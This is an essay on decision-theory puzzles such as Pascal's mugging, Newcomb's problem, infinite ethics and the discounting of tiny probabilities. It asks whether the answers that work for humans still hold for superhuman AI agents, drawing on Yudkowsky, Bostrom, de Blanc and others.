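# Solutions to decision puzzles that work for humans but fail for superhuman agents

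## What are the puzzles, and how can a solution depend on being human?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. Philosophers who work on it, and on related questions about what to believe and what is worth bringing about, have found puzzles in which a sensible-looking rule gives advice that almost nobody would follow. People have answers to most of these puzzles, but some of the answers work only because humans think of few possibilities, seldom meet anyone trying to exploit a rule, or are hard to predict. Here, a superhuman agent is one that considers far more hypotheses than a person, meets far more adversaries, or runs on a program that others can copy, rerun and read. An answer that works well for a person may be useless to such an agent, though occasionally the agent can make better use of it than a person can.

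The best-known of the puzzles comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post that put the problem to philosophers. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. That number is too large to write out in full with all the matter in the known universe. He is almost certainly lying, but the chance that he is telling the truth is not zero, and the number of lives is so large that multiplying the two gives an enormous expected loss. By this calculation, the victim should pay. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies believing in God. The mugger's number is finite, so objections that rely on the peculiar properties of infinity do not apply.

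Yudkowsky expected people to "wave off the whole matter with a laugh" and to plan on the likeliest story, in which the mugger is a joker after quick money. He worried about a machine that could not do the same. A programmer who builds an AI around a formula for belief and choice is not instructing a servant who might query the order. "An AI is its code," he wrote, and if the formula favours paying, the machine pays. It would give up the Earth on the same grounds. (He had in mind a program that calculates expected utilities explicitly; whether AI systems trained on human writing resemble it is another matter.)

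Yudkowsky suspected that people refuse to pay because of instincts that the formula leaves out. They may resist being exploited by arguments that "anyone could make", dislike plans that lose in the most likely outcome, or ignore very small probabilities. He could not say which instinct was responsible, or whether the instinct or the formula was wrong. He offered no solution, but said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

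### Expected utility and short descriptions of large numbers

The rule that favours paying is expected utility maximisation. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and carries a 1-in-100 chance of $150, and treat each dollar as worth one unit of utility. Buying the ticket has an expected utility of 0.01 × 150 − 1 = 0.5, and not buying it has an expected utility of zero, so the rule favours buying. It does so by the same margin if the chance is 1 in 100 million and the prize is $150 million. Under this rule, a large enough prize can make up for any probability above zero, however small, and the mugger relies on this.

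How improbable is his story, then? A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, meaning its probability before the evidence comes in, and revises it as evidence arrives. Where the priors should come from is an old difficulty. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, examines one ambitious proposal, which goes back to work by Ray Solomonoff in 1964. Treat a hypothesis as a computer program that prints out data, and give shorter programs more weight. A program n bits long contributes 2⁻ⁿ. The prior of a string of data x is the total over all the minimal programs that print something beginning with x:

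prior(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over those programs p

Each extra bit halves a program's probability because n flips of a fair coin produce any particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ. As Hutter (2007) explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Solomonoff was asking how likely a universal computer is to print a given string when fed a random program. Neth's toy example is a string of zeros. A program that prints zeros forever takes two lines of code, while one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter and several more lines. If the second program were 40 bits longer, it would start out about a trillion times less probable, so a reasoner who had seen ten zeros would bet heavily on another.

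Neth also describes two well-known weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived enough language the switch to ones is the shorter program. Also, no computer, including a superhuman agent, can calculate the prior exactly. Defenders reply that the priors for different languages converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. Neth objects that these replies cannot be combined, because the computable approximations do not always converge. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a foundation for science. It is less of a problem for the mugger, who needs only a victim that approximates the prior in one respect, by lowering a hypothesis's probability according to the length of its description and no faster.

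The trouble is that a very short description can name a very large number. Yudkowsky used the up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation:

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The mugger's 3^^^^3 has one more arrow. A small program can compute it, given unlimited time and memory, and each added arrow makes the program only a few bits longer.

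If describing a universe in which the mugger has his powers takes a million bits, the prior of his story is 2^(−1,000,000), or about 1 in 10^301,030. That is far smaller than any probability a person would state. Yet 3^^4, a tower of four threes, has about 3.6 trillion digits, and dividing it by 10^301,030 removes only about three hundred thousand of them. 3^^^^3 is so much larger than 3^^4 that the same division makes a negligible difference to it. LessWrong's wiki entry on the mugging adds that, by a theorem of Peter de Blanc, expected utilities can be undefined for an agent whose utilities grow without limit in this way.

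Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses for the running time and memory they require, as well as for their length. That would solve the mugger problem, but he called it a hack because it would also penalize ordinary astronomy. A universe in which the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop takes much less memory to run than one with real galaxies.

### Three families of puzzle

The first puzzle is the mugging. Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging* presents a milder form as a dialogue, with a promise in place of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to bring back double its value tomorrow, then ten times. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the value, Pascal reasonably replies that he doubts the man has 20,000 livres, so the bigger promise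 is less credible. The mugger then claims magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will deliver on any promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). He values the contents of his wallet at one happy day, or 1 "Util", so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 Utils, against the 1 Util he would give up, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

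Bostrom's Pascal arguably makes a mistake that a person could correct. He names a probability before he hears the offer, so he can no longer use his own good point about big promises. He could also have named a smaller probability, since anything below 1 in 10¹⁸ would have made the deal bad. Under a Solomonoff prior, a hypothesis needs only about sixty bits of description to be that improbable. Yudkowsky's mugger is harder to answer, because he can always choose a number large enough to outweigh the penalty for describing it. Bostrom also has Pascal grant at the start that his utility has no upper bound, that he is not risk-averse, and that he does not discount the future.

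According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record has set out two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor forecast that you would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that you would take both. In Nozick's version, the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that you will choose at random. The predictor has already made its forecast and placed the money, and you may now take both boxes or only the opaque one.

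| Your choice | Opaque box holds $1 million | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes, so it seems you should take both. But people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take one nearly always leave with $1,000,000. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice you make, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p. Taking one box therefore has the higher expected value when p exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

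The two arguments follow different rules of choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its act causes, and takes both boxes. Under evidential decision theory, it also counts what the act is evidence for, and takes one box. Nozick leaned towards taking both, and his reasons appear in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column. Nozick imagined a man who may have inherited a fatal gene that also disposes its carriers to scholarship. The man would prefer an academic career, but he becomes a baseball player because that choice would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice cannot change the man's genes. Of the first 148 readers who sent in solutions after an earlier column on the puzzle, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 17 said that the conditions were impossible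 or that no such predictor could exist, a reply people find attractive because nobody has ever predicted them that well.

Infinite ethics is the third family of puzzles. Carlsmith (2022), in *On infinite ethics*, notes that cosmologists take seriously the hypothesis that the universe contains infinitely many people. If it does, total welfare is infinite or has no definite value, and no finite change affects it. LessWrong's *Infinities in ethics* gives the example of whales, of which there would be infinitely many whether or not we saved them. A strict totalist, who holds that the right act is the one that maximizes total welfare, would therefore be indifferent to every finite good deed and every finite atrocity, a result that philosophers call infinitarian paralysis. The total can also depend on the order in which welfare is added. If infinitely many people have welfare +2 and infinitely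 many have −1, adding the same people's welfare in the repeating order +2, −1 gives a sum that grows for ever, while the repeating order +2, −1, −1, −1 gives one that falls for ever.

Infinite worlds are hard to compare even without adding up their total welfare. Carlsmith describes two principles that conflict, though both look hard to deny. The first is that if two worlds contain the same people, and one world is better for infinitely many of them and worse for none, it should be the better world. The second is that two worlds should be equally good if their people can be paired one to one so that both members of every pair have the same welfare, since it ought not to matter who has which life. Now suppose two worlds contain the same infinite population, and every fourth person has a good life in one, while every second person does in the other. By the first principle, the second world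 is better, because it is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody. But each world has infinitely many good lives and infinitely many that are not good, so the people can be paired, and by the second principle the worlds are equal. Carlsmith's own response to paralysis is to count the welfare that an act adds and ignore the total. That works well for someone who can make only a finite difference, but it doesn't help an agent choosing between two infinite worlds.

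### The human limits

People's answers to these puzzles depend on six limits. A person considers few hypotheses, holds coarse probabilities, meets few adversaries, is hard to predict, has a small reach, and can set an argument aside on the grounds that human reasoning often goes wrong.

Two of these are limits on what a mind can represent. Someone who hears the mugger's threat thinks of only two or three explanations, such as a joke, a fraud or a madman. An agent that approximated the Solomonoff prior would weigh many more, including some in which the threat is real and some in which paying causes the deaths. People also feel no difference between a chance of 1 in 10¹⁵ and a chance of 1 in 10³⁰. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry mentions an argument for paying, which is that if human brains cannot represent such numbers, the feeling that paying would be absurd is poor evidence that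 it is. Imprecision can also make a solution harder for people to use than for a more precise agent. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Hayden Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism (the view that any sure good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough good) includes the objection that rejecting the view would sometimes require the decision-maker to have arbitrarily precise probabilities, which people lack and a superhuman agent might come closer to having.

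An agent's exposure to adversaries, its predictability and the reach of its influence depend more on its situation than on its intelligence. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that taking such threats seriously would let anyone "yank my chain" with a few unfounded assertions about big numbers, and that word would get around. The danger is slight for a person, because few strangers will ever try it, but a program that deals with millions of people will meet many more who do. Predictability can be a problem even for a fairly unintelligent program, because anyone with a copy can run it on a question in advance and see what it does. Carlsmith notes that, on current science, the speed of light and the growth of entropy keep our causal influence finite. This limit also applies to a superhuman agent, unless the science changes or the agent cares about more than what it causes.

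Permission to set an argument aside is the hardest of the six to classify. When Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, he was relying on good evidence that people talk themselves into nonsense through steps that look valid. A better reasoner has less evidence of this kind against itself, but it may still have some.

### Removing one limit at a time

We can test whether a solution depends on a limit by removing that limit, leaving the others in place, and checking whether the solution still gives the same answer for the same reason. Suppose a woman refuses the mugger because the chance is too small to bother with, but in fact she cannot tell 1 in 10²⁰ from zero. If she were given exact probabilities, she would lose this reason, because she could then multiply the chance by the payoff. She might still refuse for a different reason, perhaps because she values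 no outcome above some fixed ceiling. Her refusal would then depend on the ceiling, which would need its own test.

Some solutions may still work when every human limit is removed, and those are correct for everyone. Others are correct only for an agent that has a particular limit. For example, it is sensible for a person to delete every email that promises a fortune, because checking them would take more time than the likely gain is worth. An agent that could check each one instantly and effortlessly would have no reason to delete them without checking. Some supposed solutions merely describe what people do. The fact that people laugh at the mugger explains why he gets no money, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to refuse him, including an agent with no sense of the absurd.

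Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that a theory can work in ordinary contexts and break down at the extremes, as classical mechanics does for very small masses and very high speeds. An engineer does nothing wrong by using classical mechanics to design a bridge, and much the same is true of someone who follows a rule that is correct only for limited agents. The comparison is imperfect, though, because physicists can check classical mechanics against a better theory to see roughly where it fails, and there is no agreed better theory for human decision rules. Finding where those rules fail therefore takes argument, case by case.

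Much of the philosophical debate leaves out human limits. Tarsney (2026), who defends a position between fanaticism and its denial in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes the dispute to concern ideal rationality. This is what rationality requires of an agent without cognitive limitations, and people should in some sense try to approximate it. By that standard, a person's inability to think about very small numbers may be a fair excuse, but it does not answer the fanatic. A superhuman agent still falls short of Tarsney's ideal agent, which has no cognitive limits and knows every moral fact relevant to its choice. Like people, the superhuman agent cannot compute the Solomonoff prior. It may also be mistaken about what is worth wanting, and it may have enemies who are running a copy of it.

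## Do the mugger's promise and its opposite cancel out?

Most people answer the mugger by saying that the opposite of his story could also be true. He may kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get five dollars, but he may also kill them if he does. Since nobody can say which is more likely, they argue, the two possibilities cancel and the victim should keep his money. An early commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* made this point, and added that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might kill huge numbers of people in some world outside our own. People type it anyway, because they have no more reason to think it will kill people than save them.

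This reply began as the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, which holds that other possible gods might offer the same infinite reward to people who don't believe in the Christian one. Yudkowsky's example is a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. The Philosophers' Magazine credits the objection to the eighteenth-century French philosopher Diderot. Infinite stakes help the objection, because a 1-in-10 chance of infinite happiness and a 1-in-1,000 chance of it both have infinite expected utility. By that calculation it doesn't matter which god is likelier, though few people would be indifferent between a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance. In *The Many-Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan (2018) distinguishes an "ambitious" version of the objection from a "modest" one and argues that the ambitious version, the one people usually raise, fails.

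The mugger's stakes are finite, so the probabilities matter again. Most people still find the reply satisfying, because they can think of only a few explanations for what the mugger is doing. They can say only that he is absurdly unlikely to kill 3^^^^3 people, whether they pay him or refuse. Since they can't tell the two chances apart, they naturally treat them as equal.

### A very small imbalance

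Suppose an agent can calculate the two probabilities. It finds a chance of about 10⁻³⁰ that refusing will cost 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and a chance of about 10⁻³⁰ that paying will cost the same number. But the figures differ by one part in 10¹⁰, and refusing is the more dangerous. The difference between them is 10⁻³⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, and the net expected effect of paying is

10⁻⁴⁰ × 10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁶⁰ lives saved.

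No person could notice such an imbalance. The two probabilities would have to agree to about seventy significant figures to bring its expected effect below one life. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even the number of figures required would be too long to write out. This is why Yudkowsky thought "whatever tiny differentials existed" would determine the AI's choice.

The probabilities need not balance exactly, because the mugger's words are evidence. When the first commenter asked why refusing should be more dangerous than paying, another answered "Because he said so", reasoning that people keep their promises and threats more often than they would by chance. Others objected that a being from outside the Matrix is not a person in the usual sense, so what we know about people may not apply to him. And if he is lying about that, the lie is so outrageous that he deserves no trust. These are good reasons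 to think his words are very weak evidence. But in the example, evidence that shifts the odds by even one part in ten billion is worth 10⁶⁰ lives. For the possibilities to cancel, his words would have to be no evidence at all, or something else would have to offset them exactly.

The Solomonoff prior makes exact balance even less likely. If the simplest program in which the mugger keeps his word is one bit shorter than the simplest program in which he does the reverse, it has twice the prior probability, which is a much bigger imbalance than one part in ten billion.

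An imbalance isn't necessarily a reason to pay. The mugger might be testing people and punishing those who give in to threats, and this could be more likely than the mugger keeping the promise. The money might also do more good elsewhere. A malaria charity could save a child who grows up to discover other dimensions and rescues 10¹⁰⁰ people living in them. This would take a long chain of coincidences, but so would the mugger's story, and it isn't obvious which is less likely. An agent that does the calculation may therefore refuse, but only because of a tiny difference between two far-fetched stories, and another such difference could persuade it to give up the Earth.

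Rounding can make the promise and its opposite appear to cancel out when they don't, much as it does for people. Computers usually store decimals to about sixteen significant figures, so a program might treat two probabilities as equal when they differ only in the twentieth. A more precise program would distinguish them.

### De Blanc's theorem

An agent that considers every computable hypothesis has infinitely many possibilities to balance, and its expected utilities may be undefined. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a short unfinished note, gives the example of a program that plays back a stored record of everything you have observed, then simulates a long happy life m^^^m times. The program fits all your evidence because it contains that record. Its length is a fixed number of bits, C, plus about log₂ m bits to specify m, so its prior is about 2^(−C) ÷ m. Raising m from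 2 to 3 makes the prior a third smaller but increases the number of lives from 4 to 3^^^3. For an agent that values every happy life equally, the contributions from all values of m add up to infinity.

Each of these programs has a twin that simulates lives of misery, and the twins contribute an infinite negative total. The combined total depends on how the agent groups the programs. Pairing each program with its twin gives zero, but other groupings can give other totals. For example, the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … comes to 0 if we group it as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, and to 1 if we group it as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …. The agent has no reason to prefer one grouping to another.

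De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general result of this kind. He models the world as an unknown function that takes a whole number representing the agent's act and returns another representing the outcome. The agent has tried a finite number of acts and assigns a positive probability to every computable function that matches the results so far. These probabilities need not be computable, but they must have a positive computable lower bound. Under these assumptions, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. If it is unbounded, the expected utility of every untried act is undefined.

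The proof compares how fast the payoffs of successive hypotheses can grow with how fast their probabilities can shrink. Number all programs, and let k be an untried act. Let B(x) be the largest output that any program up to number x gives for input k, leaving out those that never finish. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure the most that a halting program of a given size can do, and it exceeds any computable function at infinitely many points. Suppose instead that B exceeded some computable function only finitely often. Adding a large enough constant to that function would give a computable function, F, that is greater than B everywhere. But one can write a program that finds its own number, p, and outputs F(p). B(p) must then be at least F(p), a contradiction.

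De Blanc next turns each program into a hypothesis about the world. The hypothesis reproduces every result so far. For any new act, it returns the first outcome whose utility is guaranteed to be at least as large, in absolute size, as the program's output for k. Now take the probability floor for each of these hypotheses and divide 1 by it. Let q(x) be the largest result, rounded up, among the hypotheses built from programs up to number x. A computer can calculate q, so B(x) is at least q(x) infinitely often. Whenever that happens, the hypothesis built from the program with the largest output satisfies

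size of utility ≥ B(x) ≥ q(x) ≥ 1 ÷ probability.

Its probability times its utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value. The expected utility is a sum with infinitely many such terms, so it can't converge.

The sum still fails to converge if the agent compares paying with refusing one hypothesis at a time and adds up the differences. This method cancels any payoff the two acts share, and the hypotheses in this proof have the same payoff for every untried act. But for each of these hypotheses there is another, only slightly longer, that gives the huge payoff if the agent pays and a fixed ordinary outcome if it refuses. That payoff doesn't cancel, so the same reasoning as before applies to the sum of the differences.

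A real machine can't go through every computable function, so it has to stop somewhere. Its total will be finite but will depend mostly on the last few enormous payoffs it included. A person who considers only whether the mugger is joking, lying or mad never reaches those payoffs. More computing power makes the problem worse in this respect, because an agent that does reach them may find that its estimate of the value of paying changes sign with each new batch of hypotheses.

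*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a post on LessWrong, tried to find an exception to the theorem. It used a set of hypotheses in which the first pays at most 2, the second at most 4, the third at most 8 and so on, while each is a quarter as probable as the one before. The expected utility then can't exceed 3, even though the utility function is unbounded. The attempt failed, as its author conceded, because de Blanc's agent can't choose its hypotheses and must include every computable function that fits the data. The discussion also produced a way to avoid the theorem by giving zero probability to ideas supported only by the fact that nobody has ruled them out, such as the idea that the laws of physics hold on every day except October 21, 2011.

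One commenter warned that the result is easy to oversell, because it requires the agent to be able to compute a minimum probability for each program, even when it can't tell whether the program will ever produce an answer. A prior that assigns lower probabilities to larger promised payoffs, like the leverage penalty, might not meet this condition. The Solomonoff prior does, because a program's length is enough to set the minimum.

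### Four ways out

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that plan. Such an agent acts and observes in repeated cycles and compares policies, rules that fix what it does in every situation it might meet. If its utility depends on what it perceives, and is unbounded in both directions in a way that a program can verify, then the expected utility of every policy is undefined. More evidence doesn't help, because the hypotheses responsible reproduce the agent's past observations exactly, so those observations can't make them less probable.

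De Blanc lists four assumptions that one could change. The first is that utility depends on the agent's perceptions instead of the world itself. He calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, since it is like supposing that people care about perceiving their friends and not about the friends themselves. Without it his theorem would not apply, though a similar one might. The second is that utility is computable. If the value of a sequence of perceptions were the length of the shortest program that could produce it, which is uncomputable, utility would be unbounded but expected utility would be finite. That is a strange thing to want, though. The third is that utility is unbounded. He thinks bounding the utility function is perhaps the simplest approach, and it guarantees that expected utility converges. The fourth is that the agent considers every computable environment. It could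 use a smaller hypothesis space, since "perhaps not all computable environments should be considered".

People already have a smaller hypothesis space because almost all computable worlds never occur to them, so they need no principle for leaving those worlds out. A superhuman agent that can think of them does need one, and the principle has to exclude every family of hypotheses whose payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink. But an excluded hypothesis has zero probability, and it stays at zero whatever the agent later observes. Someone who had given strange physics zero probability in 1800 could never have come to believe in quantum mechanics. People can recover from overlooking a hypothesis, because they haven't permanently ruled it out.

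### Symmetry where there is no evidence

Cancellation often works in ordinary life. Helping an old woman across the road disturbs the air, which could cause a hurricane years later. But the act seems as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one, so we ignore the possibility. We are right to do so even if the two chances differ slightly. If helping her raised the chance of a hurricane that kills 10,000 people by 10⁻²⁴, the expected harm would be 10⁻²⁰ deaths, which is negligible. Approximate balance is enough here because the harm a hurricane can do is limited. The mugger can always name a larger number, so his promise and its opposite would have to balance exactly.

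An agent can reasonably treat the two possibilities as exactly balanced if its evidence is perfectly symmetrical. If you know nothing about a coin except that it has two sides, swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" changes nothing you know. Paying and refusing aren't symmetrical in this way, because the mugger asked for payment. Even if he had said nothing, the two acts would differ in many ways that might matter to someone outside the simulation. A person who can't think of any of these differences may feel entitled to treat the acts alike. But as an agent learns more and considers more hypotheses, it will find the differences, and then it has no reason to expect their effects to balance.

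### Hypotheses the agent has not thought of

A better defence of cancellation appeals to explanations that the agent hasn't thought of. Suppose it gives these a total probability of 1%, which is 10²⁸ times the probability it gave to the mugger's threat. If some of them involve stakes as large as his, they matter far more than his story does, and the agent can't say whether they favour paying or refusing. According to this defence, they therefore cancel, and the agent should keep the five dollars.

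*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) calls this kind of ignorance limited awareness. By its definition, an agent is aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, for example, the people who chose it over coal were presumably unaware of climate change, one of the best reasons for their choice. In a more everyday case, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat considers only whether her rent will rise, and then realises that her landlord might sell.

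An agent can allow for such surprises with a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of the above". When the tenant thinks of the sale, she divides her catch-all into "the landlord sells" and whatever is left. Steele and Stefánsson reject a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be, because the agent would have to grasp every possibility, including those she can't articulate, to make sense of it. They accept a "subjective" catch-all, which covers whatever the agent thinks she may have left out. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls more generally. On her view, becoming aware of new possibilities means becoming able to make finer distinctions, and standard Bayesian reasoning can describe this well.

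The mugger's victim needs only a subjective catch-all, which both sides allow him, but it's hard for him to know what value to give it. Not knowing which act the missing hypotheses favour doesn't mean that they favour neither. He may have weak reasons to think they favour paying and other weak reasons to think they favour refusing, with no way to weigh the two. The acts then aren't tied, because he can't compare them. The defence relies on the five dollars to settle the choice. Five dollars is enough to break an exact tie, but it can't settle a comparison between unknown quantities that may be as large as 10⁶⁰ lives.

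The agent has to do something, but it can't justify relying on its best guess, which would have to be accurate to dozens of significant figures. Nothing in its evidence could support the later ones. A person can keep her money for other reasons, such as needing it or thinking it wrong to reward threats, but an agent built only to maximize total welfare has no such reasons.

The defence gets weaker as the agent becomes aware of more hypotheses. Each hypothesis it thinks of moves out of the catch-all and gets its own probability and payoffs, and the payoffs will rarely be the same for both acts. Discovering the hypothesis may also give the agent evidence about the hypotheses still in the catch-all, and so upset any balance it had assumed among them.

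Even a superhuman agent always has possibilities it hasn't considered, so it never gets rid of the catch-all. A proof in the discussion of *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* shows that no program can list all of de Blanc's hypotheses and nothing else. If one could, we could use the list to build a new function that fits the data but differs from the first function on the list at the first untried input, from the second at the second, and so on. This function would belong on the list, but it would differ from every function there. But a superhuman agent has less excuse than a person for assuming that the possibilities it hasn't considered cancel out, because it has seen many more new hypotheses upset its earlier estimates.

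### General utility functions in universal AI

Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deals with a related kind of ignorance in AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a fully general agent. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight that falls as its complexity rises, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Some of its hypotheses predict events up to some point and then stop. No algorithm can identify and remove them all, so some of the probability goes missing. For example, if a history has a probability of 0.5 and the probabilities of its possible next steps add up to 0.4, then 0.1 is missing.

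Researchers have often treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as complete ignorance about what happens next. The agent considers every way of distributing the missing 0.1 among the possible futures, and judges its policy by the worst such distribution. This amounts to replacing the expected value with a Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add to 1.

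Whether the end of a history is interpreted as death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action earns 1 point, and a risky action earns 2 but has a 1-in-2 chance of ending the history. Points are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, and the weight halves at each later step. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the history means death, always choosing the risky action is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst possible future still earns 1 point at every step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward, and the risky policy is worth 4/3. So an agent's reserve for the unknown can determine its choice, and the agent can't learn from evidence alone how to value that reserve.

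Wyeth and Hutter also let AIXI pursue goals other than reward. They show that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function. A utility function is continuous if longer initial parts of a history determine its utility more and more closely, so events far enough in the future hardly matter. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, it should press the button eventually, but it can always do better by waiting one more step.

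This does not make cancellation work for the mugger's victim. AIXI has a finite number of possible actions and observations at each step, and in that setting every continuous utility function is bounded. The result therefore doesn't cover an agent that values each additional life as much as the last, without limit. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as "exploratory and not very deep", and they acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. An agent that does assume the worst can get close to exact cancellation, because it gives the missing probability the same lowest value whether it pays or refuses. But this works only if the same amount of probability is missing in both cases and there is a limit to how bad things can get.

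## Can an agent ignore tiny probabilities or cap huge stakes?

If the mugger's promise and its opposite don't cancel, his victim needs another reason to keep her five dollars. She could treat the chance that he is telling the truth as zero because it is so small. Or she could cap her utility, so that no number of lives matters enough to make up for such long odds. People find both answers natural. A programmer could also build either one into a machine, so they look more useful than dismissing the mugger as ridiculous.

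### Rounding down

Nicolaus Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who devised the St Petersburg game, suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. In his game, a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The chance of winning $2ⁿ is 1 in 2ⁿ, so each prize adds $1 to the expected winnings, and there are infinitely many prizes. Someone who maximizes expected winnings would therefore pay any price for a ticket, even though three players in four win $4 or less.

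Suppose a player ignores every outcome with a probability below 10⁻³⁰. The chance that the first head comes on toss 99 is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so she counts that prize. The chance for toss 100 is about 0.8 × 10⁻³⁰, so she ignores that prize and all the larger ones. Each of the 99 prizes she counts adds $1, so she values the ticket at $99. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay by the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, gives the same figure. In 2019, Bradley Monton defended ignoring tiny probabilities and named the practice "Nicolausian discounting" after Bernoulli. He would pay $50 for a ticket, which implies a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

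*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) compares several ways to ignore unlikely outcomes. In the naive version, the agent assumes that no outcome with a probability below the threshold will happen, and calculates expected utility from the rest. Under stochastic discounting, the agent starts from zero and adds each increase in value, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much, until that chance falls below the threshold. It treats losses the same way. This method values the St Petersburg ticket at $101. Under tail discounting, the agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores both ends.

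The naive version of ignoring tiny probabilities, which drops every outcome below a fixed threshold, fails when every outcome is improbable. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large N and pays you that many dollars. Suppose N is 2 million and the threshold is 1 in a million. You would win about $1 million on average and could lose at most $1, but each result is too unlikely to count, so you have no basis for deciding whether to play.

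Any event can be divided into outcomes with tiny probabilities if you describe it finely enough. Clatterbuck's example is a drive to the shops with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a crash. If the drive is five miles long, the chance of crashing in any particular inch is about 1 in 32 billion. A driver who ignored chances that small and considered each inch separately would not wear a seat belt. People avoid this problem because they think of a crash as one event. An agent that distinguished 10⁴⁰ equally likely ways for the day to go would find every one of them below a threshold of 10⁻³⁰. The naive version therefore depends on a human limit on how finely outcomes are distinguished, and a superhuman agent couldn't use it.

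Stochastic and tail discounting avoid the problem because they depend on the chance of an outcome at least as good, or at least as bad, as a given one. The chance of something as bad as a crash is 1 in 100,000 however finely the driver divides the road. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, favour the tail version over the naive one, and use the ignored extreme outcomes to break ties. Otherwise an agent would be indifferent between two free missiles, one twice as likely as the other to save the Earth, if both chances were below the threshold. But they also find the awkward consequence that, close to the threshold, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives may be no better than a chance of creating one, if the chance of creating one is a few trillionths of a percent higher.

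### Monton's one-life argument

Monton's main argument for a threshold is that, "because one only lives once", it makes sense to avoid acts that will probably make one's life go badly, even if they maximize expected utility. This argument doesn't depend on the limits of human thought. Clatterbuck illustrates it with a choice between a certain 990 and a bet that pays 1 million with probability 0.001 and otherwise loses 10. The bet's expected value is slightly higher, at 990.01. Over millions of rounds the bet would earn more, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose 10 when she could have had 990.

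*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to the mugger. Suppose someone offers to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, with a 10⁻²¹ chance of delivering, and you could accept one such deal every second for 60 years. That makes about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none of them ever pays off is 0.999999999998. The post proposes ignoring a probability if you would expect the event to happen less than once in your lifetime. (As one commenter replied, this would rule out seat belts too, so the cut-off would have to be much lower.)

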